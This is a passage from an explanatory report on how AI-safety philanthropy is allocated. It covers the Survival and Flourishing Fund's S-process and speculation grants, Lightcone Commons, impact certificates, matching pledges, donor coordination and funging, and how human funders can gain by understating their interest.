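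The 2026 recommenders included several people with large audiences. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026) announced joining the Main Track as a recommender and urged listeners to apply. In *Open Thread 428*, the writer Scott Alexander mentioned helping to evaluate grants and told readers about the deadline. Such invitations can attract applicants who don't know anyone at the fund, but they also increase the number of applications to read.

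Mowshowitz says the core process had not changed since 2021 except for a preliminary round of evaluations. The software had improved, partly through AI tools, and the projects were much better. But more than 200 applications remained even after the first filter, and nobody could keep track of them all.

Mowshowitz also criticises using one number to cover many conflicting considerations. A recommender might think that a project's research is excellent, that its leader manages people badly, and that another funder would probably pay for it anyway. The curve has to combine all three. When another recommender enters a lower value, nobody can tell from the curves whether they disagree about the research or the other funder. Recommenders can settle this by discussion for a few projects, but they don't have time to do so for 200. Mowshowitz sees no obvious solution, since separate scores would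 make an already complicated process harder to use.

### When recommenders gain by entering false values

A recommender can sometimes direct more money by hiding how much they like a project. Suppose A and B now both value Q at 10 per dollar. A's second choice is P, at 9, and B's is R, also at 9. Neither sees any value in the other's second choice. As before, each recommender has $100,000 and each project can use $100,000.

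If both recommenders are honest, they each pay $50,000 towards Q and $50,000 towards their second choice. But if A enters 8 for Q, the program spends all of A's money on P and leaves B to pay for the whole of Q. By A's true values, the result improves from 1.45 million to 1.9 million, but B loses because R gets nothing. If B does the same, P and R get full funding and nobody pays for Q, the project they both like best. The result is then worth only 900,000 to each of them.

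This kind of dishonesty is tempting because recommenders can watch the simulated grants change as they edit, and can bend a curve until the program produces the grant they want. A curve made this way may give a bad result if the funder later changes how much money each person directs. For example, if A assumes that B will pay for Q and the funder then cuts B's share, Q may get much less than A wanted. An honest curve is safer because it gives the program a sensible instruction for any amount of money.

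Mowshowitz agrees that recommenders can game the system to some extent, but thinks they cannot do so without making it obvious, which defeats the purpose. He thinks the Survival and Flourishing Fund has been unusually good at getting people to cooperate and shutting out those who try to exploit the process. Funders can give less money to a recommender they distrust, change the final grants or decline to invite that person again. Three of the 2025 recommenders were anonymous to the public but not to Tallinn, who had to decide how much to trust each of them.

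These defences should work well against crude manipulation. If A tells a meeting that Q is the best project in the round and then enters a zero, everyone will notice. A drop from 10 to 8 is harder to judge, because recommenders are supposed to change their minds after a discussion. A might have heard a good criticism of Q or noticed that B was likely to pay for it. The process relies on trust for small changes like this, and trust is easier to maintain among twelve people who hope to return than in a large, changing group.

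The program could make it less useful to report strategic values by funding widely shared favourites first and charging everyone who likes them. But recommenders could then avoid the charge by claiming not to like those projects. The synthetic mean recommender has a similar weakness, because someone who badly wants P can reduce Q's average by lowering their own value for Q. Equal weighting limits each person's total influence, but they can still choose where to use it.

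### Why individuals find it harder to use

The researcher who wants $50,000 for eight months could not apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on her own. Individuals must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply, and the fund does not help them find one. A charity would need to check her work and set up the sponsorship before either of them knew whether she would be funded.

The process is also slow, with each round taking about six to eight months. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations in September, with grantees receiving their money by the end of the year. If the researcher had started her eight-month project when applications closed, she could have finished it before the main payment arrived.

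She also has to compete for recommenders' attention with organisations that could use much larger grants. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, but they choose which ones to study closely. An hour spent on a $1 million request could affect far more money than an hour spent on her $50,000 proposal, even if her project is better per dollar.

Individuals do get funded, however. In 2025 the process recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor. All three had sponsors and had received speculation grants, which totalled $540,000, about three-quarters of what they were due to receive overall. Early grants can therefore solve much of the timing problem for people who know how to get them. The examples are less encouraging for a newcomer with a small project, since even the smallest recommendation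 was four times what the researcher wants.

One suggestion is for recommenders to name researchers whose judgement they trust, and for those researchers to name others in turn. A program could use this network to rank small individual grants without a recommender having to read each application. This would save recommenders time and draw on technical knowledge they lack. But a talented person whom nobody in the network knew would still have trouble getting a grant.

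*Lightcone Commons* uses a version of the S-process that suits individuals better, and plans a round every three months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its recommenders to look at every application, but *Lightcone Commons* lets evaluators ignore subjects they know little about. Specialists therefore have more time for a small technical proposal, as long as one of them works on its subject. If the researcher applied just after a deadline, she would wait about five months for an answer, but she would not have to find a charity first.

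## Early grants that a later decision repays

A round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, and a researcher whose salary ends next month may have found another job before the round is over. The fund therefore lets about 40 people approve speculation grants without waiting for the round. When the recommenders finish, the fund subtracts the early money from the amount they recommend for the project. It also raises or lowers the budget of the person who approved the early grant, depending on how highly the recommenders valued that grant. Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement.

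### Who approves a speculation grant

The fund calls these approvers speculators. Tallinn provides all the money, and he or one of the fund's advisers picks the speculators. The program started in 2022 with about 20 speculators and $4 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. The computer scientist Aaronson (2022) told readers in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that he had $200,000 of it to distribute. By February 2025 the combined budget had reached about $20 million, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. Speculators never hold the money themselves. Each budget is an entry in the fund's spreadsheet that records how much of a speculator's advice the fund plans to follow.

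Applicants use one form to apply for both a speculation grant and the next round. Urgent applications also require the full form, because the recommenders will need it later. Any speculator can approve a grant alone, though the fund expects them to tell the others.

The fastest decisions take a week. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month, and a charity usually has the money about 20 business days after approval. But checks at the donor-advised fund that pays the grant can add one to three months. In a bad case the applicant waits about five months, which is too long for someone whose salary ends next month.

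### The grant as an entry ticket

A project normally needs a speculation grant to enter the round, so speculators have until two weeks after the application deadline to approve one. For the main round of 2026, that date was 6 May. They can still approve grants later, but those projects go into the following round.

Many speculation grants seem to serve mainly to get a project considered for a larger grant. Of the 88 recommendations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed for 2025, 82 went to projects with a speculation grant, and half of those grants were for $40,000 or less. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, got a $20,000 speculation grant and later a recommendation for $754,000. An early $20,000 seems unlikely to solve an emergency for an organisation of that size, so the speculator probably just wanted recommenders to consider SecureBio.

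The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds received a speculation grant. Recommenders rarely evaluate an application without one, so the share would be high however many applicants the speculators turned down.

Suppose 1,000 projects apply, speculators approve 200, and recommenders add eight others. Then 96 per cent of the 208 evaluated applications have a speculation grant, although speculators approved only 20 per cent of applicants. If 250 projects had applied instead, speculators would have approved 80 per cent of them, but the share of evaluated applications with a speculation grant would still be 96 per cent. To work out their chances, applicants would need to know how many projects asked for a speculation grant. The 200 or more applications that Mowshowitz faced in 2026 include only the projects that succeeded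 in getting one.

### How the round changes a speculator's budget

If a project has already received Y dollars and the round's recommendation is Z, the fund pays a further max(0, Z − Y). For example, if the early grant was $50,000 and the recommendation is $120,000, the fund pays another $70,000. If the recommendation is $30,000, the fund pays nothing more, but the project keeps the whole $50,000, and the fund does not carry the $20,000 difference into later rounds.

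The speculator's budget changes by a different rule:

```
new budget = old budget - grant + v × (S / V)

v = value of this grant, according to the recommenders
V = value of all the speculation grants in the round
S = amount Tallinn sets aside to refill speculators' budgets
```

To find v, the software counts the most valuable dollar in the round as worth $1, then measures the early grant against that dollar using the recommenders' marginal value functions. In the fund's example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute. That grant is worth $33,000 according to the recommenders' functions. Tallinn sets S at three times V, so Alice gets back $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. If Alice is also a recommender in that round, the fund leaves out her functions when it values her grant.

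Tallinn controls the size of the programme by choosing S, the amount he sets aside. If S equals the total the speculators spent, their combined budget stays the same, and only those whose grants were better than average per dollar get back more than they spent.

The rule also favours small grants. Suppose the first dollar given to a popular project is worth $1, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000. The first $20,000 is then worth $19,600, but the first $400,000 is worth only $240,000. If S is 1.5 times V, a speculator who gave $20,000 gets back $29,400, while one who gave $400,000 gets back $360,000 and loses $40,000. A speculator who wants a bigger budget should therefore make many small grants to likely favourites, even though a project in real trouble may need the $400,000.

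### Rewarding people for predicting the round

The fund says openly that speculators who want larger budgets should make grants that will be valued highly in the next round. These rules are a useful check on speculators, who can each approve a grant alone, because those who back weak projects soon have less to spend.

Speculators who think the recommenders are wrong lose money if they act on it. A speculator with $400,000 could make eight $50,000 grants that the recommenders considered worthless, and would then have nothing left. The fund leaves that choice to the speculator. A speculator whose budget grows for years may be good at guessing what recommenders like rather than at judging projects. The guessing is easier for speculators who are also recommenders, and five of the nine named recommenders in 2025 were on the fund's list of speculators. The fund can delete a recommender's curves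 when it values that person's own grants, but it cannot undo the effect of that person's arguments on the other recommenders.

Speculators can disagree by giving an unpopular project $10,000, which makes recommenders look at it and costs little if the recommenders dislike it. The results of the last two published rounds show that some speculators have spent much more on such disagreements. The 2024 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

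| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended money that speculation grants had already paid | $3.99M | $6.15M |
| Share of all recommended money | 21% | 18% |
| Early money beyond what the round recommended | $0.85M | $0.59M |

More than half of the 2024 excess came from one early grant of $480,000 to a laboratory at the Australian National University, for which the round recommended $32,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $260,000 early that year, and the round recommended $53,000. In 2025 the institute received another $235,000 early, and the round recommended $85,000. At least one speculator was evidently willing to fund the institute without the round's agreement.

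The excess probably understates how often speculators and recommenders disagreed. In 2025, seven listed projects received more than their recommendations, and the differences add up to the full $0.59 million, so the total seems to exclude early grants to projects that the round rejected completely. Another $0.93 million of speculation grants was still unpaid when the fund announced the 2025 results, mostly because grantees first had to raise matching donations.

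The rules may also tempt speculators to fund risky projects that could do harm. A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's EA Forum announcement of the programme imagined a project that would do more harm than good on average, but had a 10 per cent chance of looking far better than everything else in the round. If a grant's value can never fall below zero, the speculator gains if the project succeeds and faces no extra penalty if it does harm.

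The size of this temptation depends on S, the money set aside. Suppose speculators make ten grants of $50,000, and the risky one turns out to be worth 100 times as much per dollar as each of the others. It then takes about 92 per cent of S. If S is $500,000, a 10 per cent chance of that outcome is worth about $46,000 to the speculator, slightly less than the grant cost. If S is $1 million, the same chance is worth about $92,000, more than the grant cost. The published rules cap the value of a grant but include no penalty for harm. However, the fund warns that a poor evaluation can damage the speculator's reputation, and Tallinn can stop listening to anyone he considers reckless.

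### Direct grants on Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons calls its early payments direct grants. A funder invites someone to be a grantor, gives them a budget, and decides whether to check each grant, leave the checks to Lightcone's staff, or let the money go out immediately. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that funders allocate to that project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project receives the rest.

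The researcher who wants $50,000 for eight months could start work with that $10,000. If the round later gave her project the full $50,000, she would receive another $40,000. If it gave her nothing, she would keep the $10,000 and the grantor would not get it back. Lightcone would also let her enter the round without a direct grant. Direct grants were to be scarce in the first round, but Lightcone eventually wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

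By default, a grantor gets back no more than they spent, however good the grant was. A grantor who starts with $100,000, spends their whole budget every quarter and recovers 80 per cent of it would have about $41,000 left after a year. Funders therefore have to decide whom to top up. Lightcone encourages them to reward grants that turn out very well and to partly refund those that narrowly miss. Partial refunds reduce what a grantor loses by disagreeing with the round, but they depend on the funder's goodwill.

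Other funders can also repay an early grant. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn pays for every speculation grant, so an early grant mostly changes when he pays. But on Lightcone Commons, a small donor's grantor can pay first and recover the money from larger funders who support the project in the round. This gives the small donor a reason to help a project even if a larger funder is likely to support it. Otherwise, it would make sense to leave the project to the larger funder.

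Lightcone's approach resembles the "venture grants" described in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. That earlier programme used some of the same speculators, and applicants who wanted a venture grant had to ask for one and explain why they couldn't wait 60 days.

### Paying for results after the work is done

The recommenders in a round usually judge a speculation grant before the project has had time to achieve much, so the speculator's reward depends on what they expect it to achieve. Retroactive funding instead pays for what a project has already achieved. Since most projects need money before they have results, investors pay the initial costs in exchange for impact certificates, which are shares in the project that a charitable buyer may purchase later.

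Manifund's *Impact certificates* explains the steps with an invented team that needs $5,000 to build a model for forecasting pandemics. Investors bid in an auction, and one of them, Ivan, pays $3,000 for half of the shares, which values the project at $6,000. While the team works, investors can trade their shares. The model turns out to be useful. A foundation decides the project was worth $18,000 and pays Ivan $9,000 for his half. He has made $6,000, but for legal reasons he can only give it to charity.

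The arrangement appeals to the foundation because recognising a success is easier than predicting one. Investors make the predictions, and they lose their own money if they are wrong.

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and Manifund's sister company, the prediction market Manifold, tried this with small forecasting-related projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Five judges then valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy the shares at the median of their estimates, for a total of $21,125. Only one project made a profit for its investors. Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifold then raised their offers for two others, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

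The most profitable project was a course on rationality at the University of Maryland. Its investor bought all of it for $300 and sold it for $7,500. The teacher, who had asked for too little, got none of the gain. Investors put the most money, $8,000, into subsidies for a prediction market that the judges didn't particularly want. Nobody bought shares in a news site called the Base Rate Times, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. Alexander believed an ordinary grant would have worked better for that project, and gave the whole trial 4 out of 10.

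The judges still disagreed when they looked back at results. One valued a project in India at $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges still had to predict how it would turn out. Alexander offered the project's investors a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if it succeeded.

Manifund ran more trials in other fields and became less enthusiastic. In its review of early 2024, it reported that investors were hard to attract and that it had found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. An earlier Manifund review had named buyers as the hardest group to recruit. Investors won't pay much for shares unless they trust that someone will buy them later, and Alexander's trial had one buyer, with a limited budget and a fixed date.

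Buyers have good reason to hesitate, because a foundation gains from buying certificates only if investors choose projects better than it does. Suppose each project costs $50,000 and one in four succeeds. Investors who back four projects spend $200,000, so they must sell the successful project's certificate for $200,000 to break even. A foundation that chose equally well could have funded all four projects itself for the same amount. If half of the investors' projects succeeded, a price of $100,000 per certificate would cover their costs. Neither Alexander's trial nor Manifund's later ones showed investors choosing better than grantmakers.

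Foundations also have to spend money on existing work when they could fund something new. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) argues for rewarding early donors, but its example makes this cost easy to see. Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in 2023, which its founder says let the group start months earlier. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving later granted to Resolution, or $32 million. That is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so Manifund values the regrantors' stake at $7.6 million.

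The calculation uses money raised as a measure of impact, and it is based on what may be the best early grant of that year. The 20 per cent stake is also a guess, and at 5 per cent it would be worth about $1.9 million. But even if Manifund is right, somebody would have had to pay the regrantors $7.6 million for a decision they had already made. The regrantors might have used that money to find the next Timaeus, but Coefficient Giving could have used it to hire alignment researchers directly.

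Manifund still thinks impact markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. In *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), one of its founders concedes that small trials were not worth the trouble and recalls that nobody signed up for a conference session they proposed on the subject. Manifund now plans demonstrations with pretend money to persuade donors that it can measure impact well.

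It also suggests that founders start ordinary companies. A small funder could buy shares early, and a large one could later pay the company a prize for good work or buy the early funder's shares at a higher price. This would need no new kind of certificate, as a reply under the EA Forum copy of the article explains. But the approach would not help the many AI safety groups that are already nonprofits, including METR, MATS and Resolution, because they have no shares to sell.

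## How several funders share the cost of one project

An investor who buys into a young company early gets more of it for each dollar, but a donor who funds a nonprofit's work early gets nothing extra and has less left for projects that nobody else supports. Lightcone Commons writes on its home page that investors all want to go first and philanthropists all want to go last, and that donors find it hard to keep giving when they seem to be paying far more than their fair share.

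### Why two willing funders may both hold back

Suppose two donors, the retired executive and a retired surgeon, want to fund the researcher who needs $50,000. Each has $50,000 left to give this year. Both think her project is worth 10 points, and either would pay for all of it if the other refused. Each also has a second choice, which is worth 6 points to that donor and nothing to the other. If both offer to fund the researcher, each gives her $25,000 and spends the other $25,000 on their second choice, where it does half as much good as $50,000 would.

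| | Surgeon offers | Surgeon waits |
|---|---|---|
| Executive offers | 13 points each | Executive 10, surgeon 16 |
| Executive waits | Executive 16, surgeon 10 | 6 points each |

The executive does better by waiting if the surgeon is going to pay (16 rather than 13), and by paying if the surgeon is not (10 rather than 6). Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Whoever looks less willing to pay does better, so the executive has a reason to claim he is short of money, invent doubts about the researcher or keep his plans to himself.

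If neither funder can tell what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each offers to pay with a probability of 4/7. Each then expects to do equally well by offering or waiting, so neither gains by changing how often it offers. Both wait 18 per cent of the time, which leaves the project they both like best unfunded. If their second choices were worth 9 points instead of 6, both would wait 67 per cent of the time.

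Real funders guess what other funders will do, even though they don't roll dice to decide. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes the same outcome, in which two donors each give to their second-favourite charity and their shared favourite gets nothing. The executive and the surgeon would get 13 points each if they split the cost, compared with an average of 11.7 if they guess. But to split it, each has to believe what the other says about being willing to pay.

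### Funging

When one funder's grant causes another to give less to the same project, funders call it "funging", from "fungible". Suppose a researcher needs $50,000 and a foundation has decided to give her whatever she still needs after other grants. If another funder gives her $20,000, the foundation gives her $30,000 instead of $50,000. She has $50,000 either way, and the other funder has in effect paid $20,000 towards the foundation's next project.

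Funging can also be partial. If the foundation cuts its grant by 60 cents for every dollar he gives, his $20,000 leaves the researcher $8,000 better off and frees $12,000 for the foundation to use elsewhere. Say he values her project at 10 points per $1,000 and the foundation's next project at 4. Each $1,000 he gives is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4, or 6.4 points. He would do better to support a project worth 7 points per $1,000 that no other funder would fund.

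Funging happens when a donor's gift to a project leads a foundation to give that project less and spend the money on its next project instead. This hurts the donor only if he values the foundation's next project less than the one he gave to.

### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky's 2014 post *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* gives the example of two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, so neither has a reason to be honest with the other. His ideal is that both tell the truth and each pays half.

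Karnofsky faced a practical case in which Good Ventures expected to give more to GiveWell's recommended charities that year than all individual donors combined. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of December and then topped up each charity to an exact target, it would have offset every individual's choice and given donors a reason to wait for it to give first. GiveWell and Good Ventures instead agreed to set and announce the foundation's grants before the main giving season.

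GiveWell also limited what it told donors during the season, because donors might cancel out one another's gifts if it reported each charity's total too often. It planned to make an announcement about a charity only when the charity was sure to receive as much money as it could use well. A donor could therefore expect a gift to raise the charity's total by the full amount, unless the charity easily reached that limit.

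GiveWell had more trouble when a donor privately told it of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor's limit was $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the donor's gift, it would have recommended $1 million less for SCI from everyone else, and the total would have stayed at $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, the total would have been $7.3 million. They agreed on the midpoint, $6.8 million.

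The donor's $1 million therefore raised SCI's total by only $500,000. That is fairer than no increase, but the total would have risen by the full $1 million if the donor had kept the gift secret, so a less scrupulous donor would still have kept quiet. A reader, David Barry, suggested weighting the two outcomes by the money each side controlled, for a total of about $6.53 million. Under that rule, a small donor would gain even less from being open with a large one.

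Good Ventures also tried paying a fixed share of what a charity could use. Under the policy described in *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, it paid only 50 per cent and left the rest to others, so a small donor's gift had no effect on the foundation's grant that year.

However, when a foundation pays a fixed share, small donors' gifts may still reduce its grants in later years. Suppose a charity carries all its unmet needs into the next year, and the foundation pays half of the remaining gap each year. An extra $100,000 from small donors this year cuts the foundation's grant by $50,000 next year, $25,000 the year after, and so on, until the cuts add up to the whole gift. A fixed share protects small donors best when the need is temporary, such as a researcher's salary for a particular year.

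In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman also thought it needlessly adversarial to guard against donors who had not yet started to hold back, and he argued that a foundation so much richer than the other donors should probably pay more than half. Karnofsky replied that when two funders like the same charity but have different second choices, full cooperation would not leave either of them to pay for it alone. Good Ventures did pay the full cost of grants it considered much better than its other options. It split the cost only when the choice was closer, because it guessed that other donors would otherwise move their money to something worse.

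Hoffman's first objection is weaker than his point about size, because donors who hold back seldom announce it. An equal split suits Alice and Bob because they are equally rich, but Good Ventures is far richer than a donor with $1,000. In 2016, according to a note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Good Ventures began basing its grants to these charities on its total giving and priorities instead of on the size of their funding gaps.

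Funders sometimes share a project's cost because different parts of it suit different funders, though most alignment projects don't divide so clearly. In 2019 the EA Meta Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund shared the cost of a two-year postdoctoral position at Harvard for the psychologist Lucius Caviola, who planned to study both effective altruism and concern for the long-term future. The first subject suited the EA Meta Fund and the second suited the Long-Term Future Fund (Long-Term Future Fund, *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, 2019).

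### Matching pledges

A funder can also make its own payment depend on what others give. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund let applicants take some or all of their money as a matching pledge from Tallinn. The recipient chooses a rate and a deadline, and Tallinn pays according to a simple rule:

```
payment = the smaller of:
    the amount pledged
    rate × outside donations received by the deadline
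```

At a rate of 2, a recipient can claim a $100,000 pledge in full by raising $50,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allowed rates from 0.25 to 4. Five of its 29 pledges are listed below, with the outside money each recipient would need to claim the full amount.

| Recipient | Pledge | Rate | Outside money needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | 3 | $90,000 | June 2026 |
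| MIRI | $1,392,000 | 1 | $1,392,000 | December 2025 |
| Timaeus | $206,000 | 0.75 | $275,000 | September 2026 |
| GovAI | $696,000 | 0.25 | $2,784,000 | September 2026 |
| FAR.AI | $719,000 | 0.25 | $2,876,000 | September 2026 |

The 29 pledges totalled $8.83 million. Speculators had already awarded $0.88 million that also depended on matching, so conditional money made up 28 per cent of everything the round recommended. Recipients would have to raise about $15.4 million to claim the full $8.83 million. Four organisations that chose the lowest matching rate would have to raise $9.1 million of that $15.4 million.

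The Survival and Flourishing Fund wants matching to bring in other donors and make recipients less dependent on Tallinn. But even a low matching rate, seemingly the hardest condition to meet, requires no extra fundraising from an organisation that was going to raise the money anyway. GovAI may have expected to raise $2.8 million from its usual supporters. If so, the pledge didn't attract any new donations, but GovAI still benefited from the higher rating the program gave applicants who accepted matching.

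Matching can also mislead the donors it is meant to attract. Suppose a charity with a $100,000 pledge at a rate of 1 tells the surgeon that a gift of $1,000 will become $2,000. Whether that is true depends on what would otherwise happen:

- If other people are going to give $150,000, they will use up the pledge without the surgeon, whose gift adds only $1,000.
- If others will give $60,000 and Tallinn would have paid the unclaimed $40,000 in some other way, the gift again adds only $1,000.
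- If others will give $60,000 and Tallinn really would keep the rest, the gift brings the charity $2,000, but it leaves Tallinn $1,000 less for other projects.

Even in the last case, the surgeon has doubled the good done only if Tallinn's other projects are worthless. If they are 80 per cent as good as this one, moving Tallinn's $1,000 does as much good as giving this one another $200. Charities could avoid most of the confusion by telling donors how much of the pledge they expect to claim anyway and what the funder will do with any unmatched money.

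Lightcone Commons no longer gives matching pledges special treatment. According to *Lightcone Commons*, applicants can still ask for one, but evaluators have to judge for themselves whether it makes a grant more cost-effective.

### A public list of what more money would do

A donor who wants to avoid funging needs to know where a larger funder has stopped funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published this information after its 2025 round in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Its staff reran the S-process program with an extra $5 million, and then with an extra $15 million.

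For the first $5 million, the staff used the curves Tallinn had already drawn to show how far he trusted each recommender. Those curves stopped there, so the staff divided the other $10 million among the recommenders in proportion to Tallinn's earlier preferences. The second estimate therefore reflects his views less precisely, although the recommenders' own curves still determined which projects received the money. The list leaves out additions that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of what the organisation had asked for.

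The amounts below come on top of what Tallinn was already giving.

| Organisation | With $5M more | With $15M more |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| FAR.AI | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Timaeus | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| Palisade Research | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| MIRI | $30,000 | $160,000 |

SecureBio would have received most of its extra money from the first $5 million. METR would have had to wait for the next $10 million, probably because recommenders thought it could use a lot of money well but liked several other projects slightly more. The list also helps organisations that narrowly missed out, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, which does not appear among the published grants but would have received $360,000 from the first $5 million.

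A donor who gives Timaeus $100,000 after reading the list can be fairly sure that Tallinn won't reduce the grant he has just announced. Tallinn might still give less the following year if recommenders see that Timaeus has money left. Donors can also overfund a project, since ten of them could each decide to fill SecureBio's $780,000 gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks people who give a significant amount to get in touch, and says it wants to learn what the list achieved. A running total of donations beside each name would do more to stop donors from all choosing the same project.

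### Dividing the credit

After a joint grant, each funder may want to know how much of the result to count as its own. Suppose the researcher can't start without the full $50,000. The executive and the surgeon give half each, and her work turns out to be worth 100 points. If either had refused, there would have been no project, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 points, and together they can claim 200, twice what the project produced.

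The opposite can happen too. If the executive and the surgeon would each have paid the whole bill alone, the project would still have gone ahead had either one dropped out. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though both paid for the project.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the result so that the shares add up to the right total. It imagines the funders joining in every possible order, records how much each one adds on arrival, and takes the average. In the first case, whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 100, so each gets 50. In the second case the first arrival adds 100 and the second adds nothing, and each gets 50 again. With two funders, the calculation comes down to this:

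```
A's share = value A achieves alone
            + half of (value together - value A alone - value B alone)
```

If funder A could achieve 20 points alone, funder B could achieve 40, and together they achieve 100, cooperation adds 40. If that gain is split equally, A's share of the total is 40 and B's is 60.

Shapley values can divide credit oddly. A donor who supplies an essential $5,000 gets as much credit as one who supplies an essential $45,000. The split also depends on who counts as a separate party. If the surgeon's half had come from two relatives who gave $12,500 each, and the project needed all three gifts, the family would get two-thirds of the credit for half of the money. Shapley values are useful for checking that several funders haven't each claimed full credit for the same success, but they are a poor guide to where the next grant should go. The executive still needs to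 know what would happen to the researcher if he gave his money to someone else.

### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

In Lightcone Commons, funders who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round, instead of negotiating the split privately.

Each funder first writes a funding order, which is a plan for spending any amount of money. A funder might support project Alpha until the next dollar would do as much good at Beta, then support both until the next dollar would do as much good at Gamma. Evaluators also write funding orders for projects, and funders can include evaluators in their own, much as Tallinn draws curves for recommenders in the S-process. When two funders include the same evaluator, they also share that cost in proportion to their budgets.

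For example, suppose one funder has $3 million and another has $1 million. The larger funder wants a project to get up to $100,000, and the smaller one wants it to get up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone, which brings its total to $75,000 as well. If they had split the first $100,000 equally, the smaller funder would have paid $100,000 in total and the larger only $50,000.

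Funders can see nearly all the evaluations and simulate where their money would go before they promise any. Habryka estimates in *Lightcone Commons* that a newcomer needs about ten hours to decide which evaluators to trust. Someone who brings their own evaluator might need only two or three hours, while a funder who wants to choose projects directly should allow about 50.

At the end of a round, every funder submits a final budget and funding order. If one of them changes anything, the others can respond, and the round ends only when every funder has approved their own list of grants. If the funders keep reacting to each other's changes without settling, Habryka can propose a compromise or remove a funder. No funder can veto another's grants. A funder who thinks a project is dangerous can criticise it and refuse to contribute, but the others can still fund it.

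Funders then have two months to pay. If a funder doesn't, Lightcone bars it from all future rounds and tries to find another funder for the affected projects. The threat of a ban matters much more to a foundation that plans to take part every three months than to a donor who only wanted to give once or whose fortune has collapsed.

Funders owe the platform's 3 per cent fee even if they send the money themselves. Very large donors get a discount on both this fee and the evaluators' 2 per cent. In a $20 million round, evaluators could together earn up to $400,000, which Lightcone Commons says will not quite match industry salaries but is better than almost anything else in the nonprofit world. Because the fee depends on how much money follows an evaluator's advice, it rewards evaluators for persuading funders as well as for being right. Once there have been enough rounds, funders can reduce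 this problem by checking how an evaluator's earlier choices turned out.

Existing funds can also join. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round. A fund can bring its own staff as evaluators and add proposals it is already considering, in the hope that someone else will share the cost. The nonprofit Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund that takes applications through the platform. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, these applications also enter the ordinary round, so applicants don't have to choose between a specialised funder and the general pool.

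### What a funder gains by understating its interest

Under the rule, funders still have a reason to hide their interest. The table below uses the earlier example of a project that the larger funder would support up to $100,000 and the smaller up to $150,000. It assumes that neither funder reacts to the other and that both have plenty of money left.

| What the funders report | Larger funder pays | Smaller funder pays | Project receives |
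|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Larger funder claims a limit of $40,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Smaller funder claims a limit of $20,000 | $95,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| They claim limits of $40,000 and $20,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 |

The larger funder saves $45,000 by pretending to care less, and the project still receives the full amount the smaller funder wants it to have. The smaller funder can save even more the same way, but the project then loses $50,000 that only the smaller funder would have paid. If both understate their interest, the project gets less than half of what either thinks it should have. Paying $120,000 here also leaves the smaller funder with less to spend on other projects, some of which the larger funder may like too.

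By default, every funder on the platform can see the others' funding orders. If the smaller funder's bill rises from $75,000 to $120,000, that funder can easily find out why and lower its own limit before approving anything. Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, thinks the system works well enough for people to participate honestly and do well. As with the S-process, doing well honestly is more likely in a small group whose members expect to meet again.

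A funder can also lower its share without saying anything false about a project. If the larger funder brings only $1 million to the round and gives away its other $2 million privately, the two budgets look equal. It then pays $50,000 towards the project instead of $75,000, and the smaller funder pays $100,000. The larger funder benefits most by keeping out the money it would have spent on projects that nobody else likes, because no one on the platform would have shared those costs anyway. It also avoids the fees on that money. Other funders can't easily detect this, since they see only what each person brings to the round.

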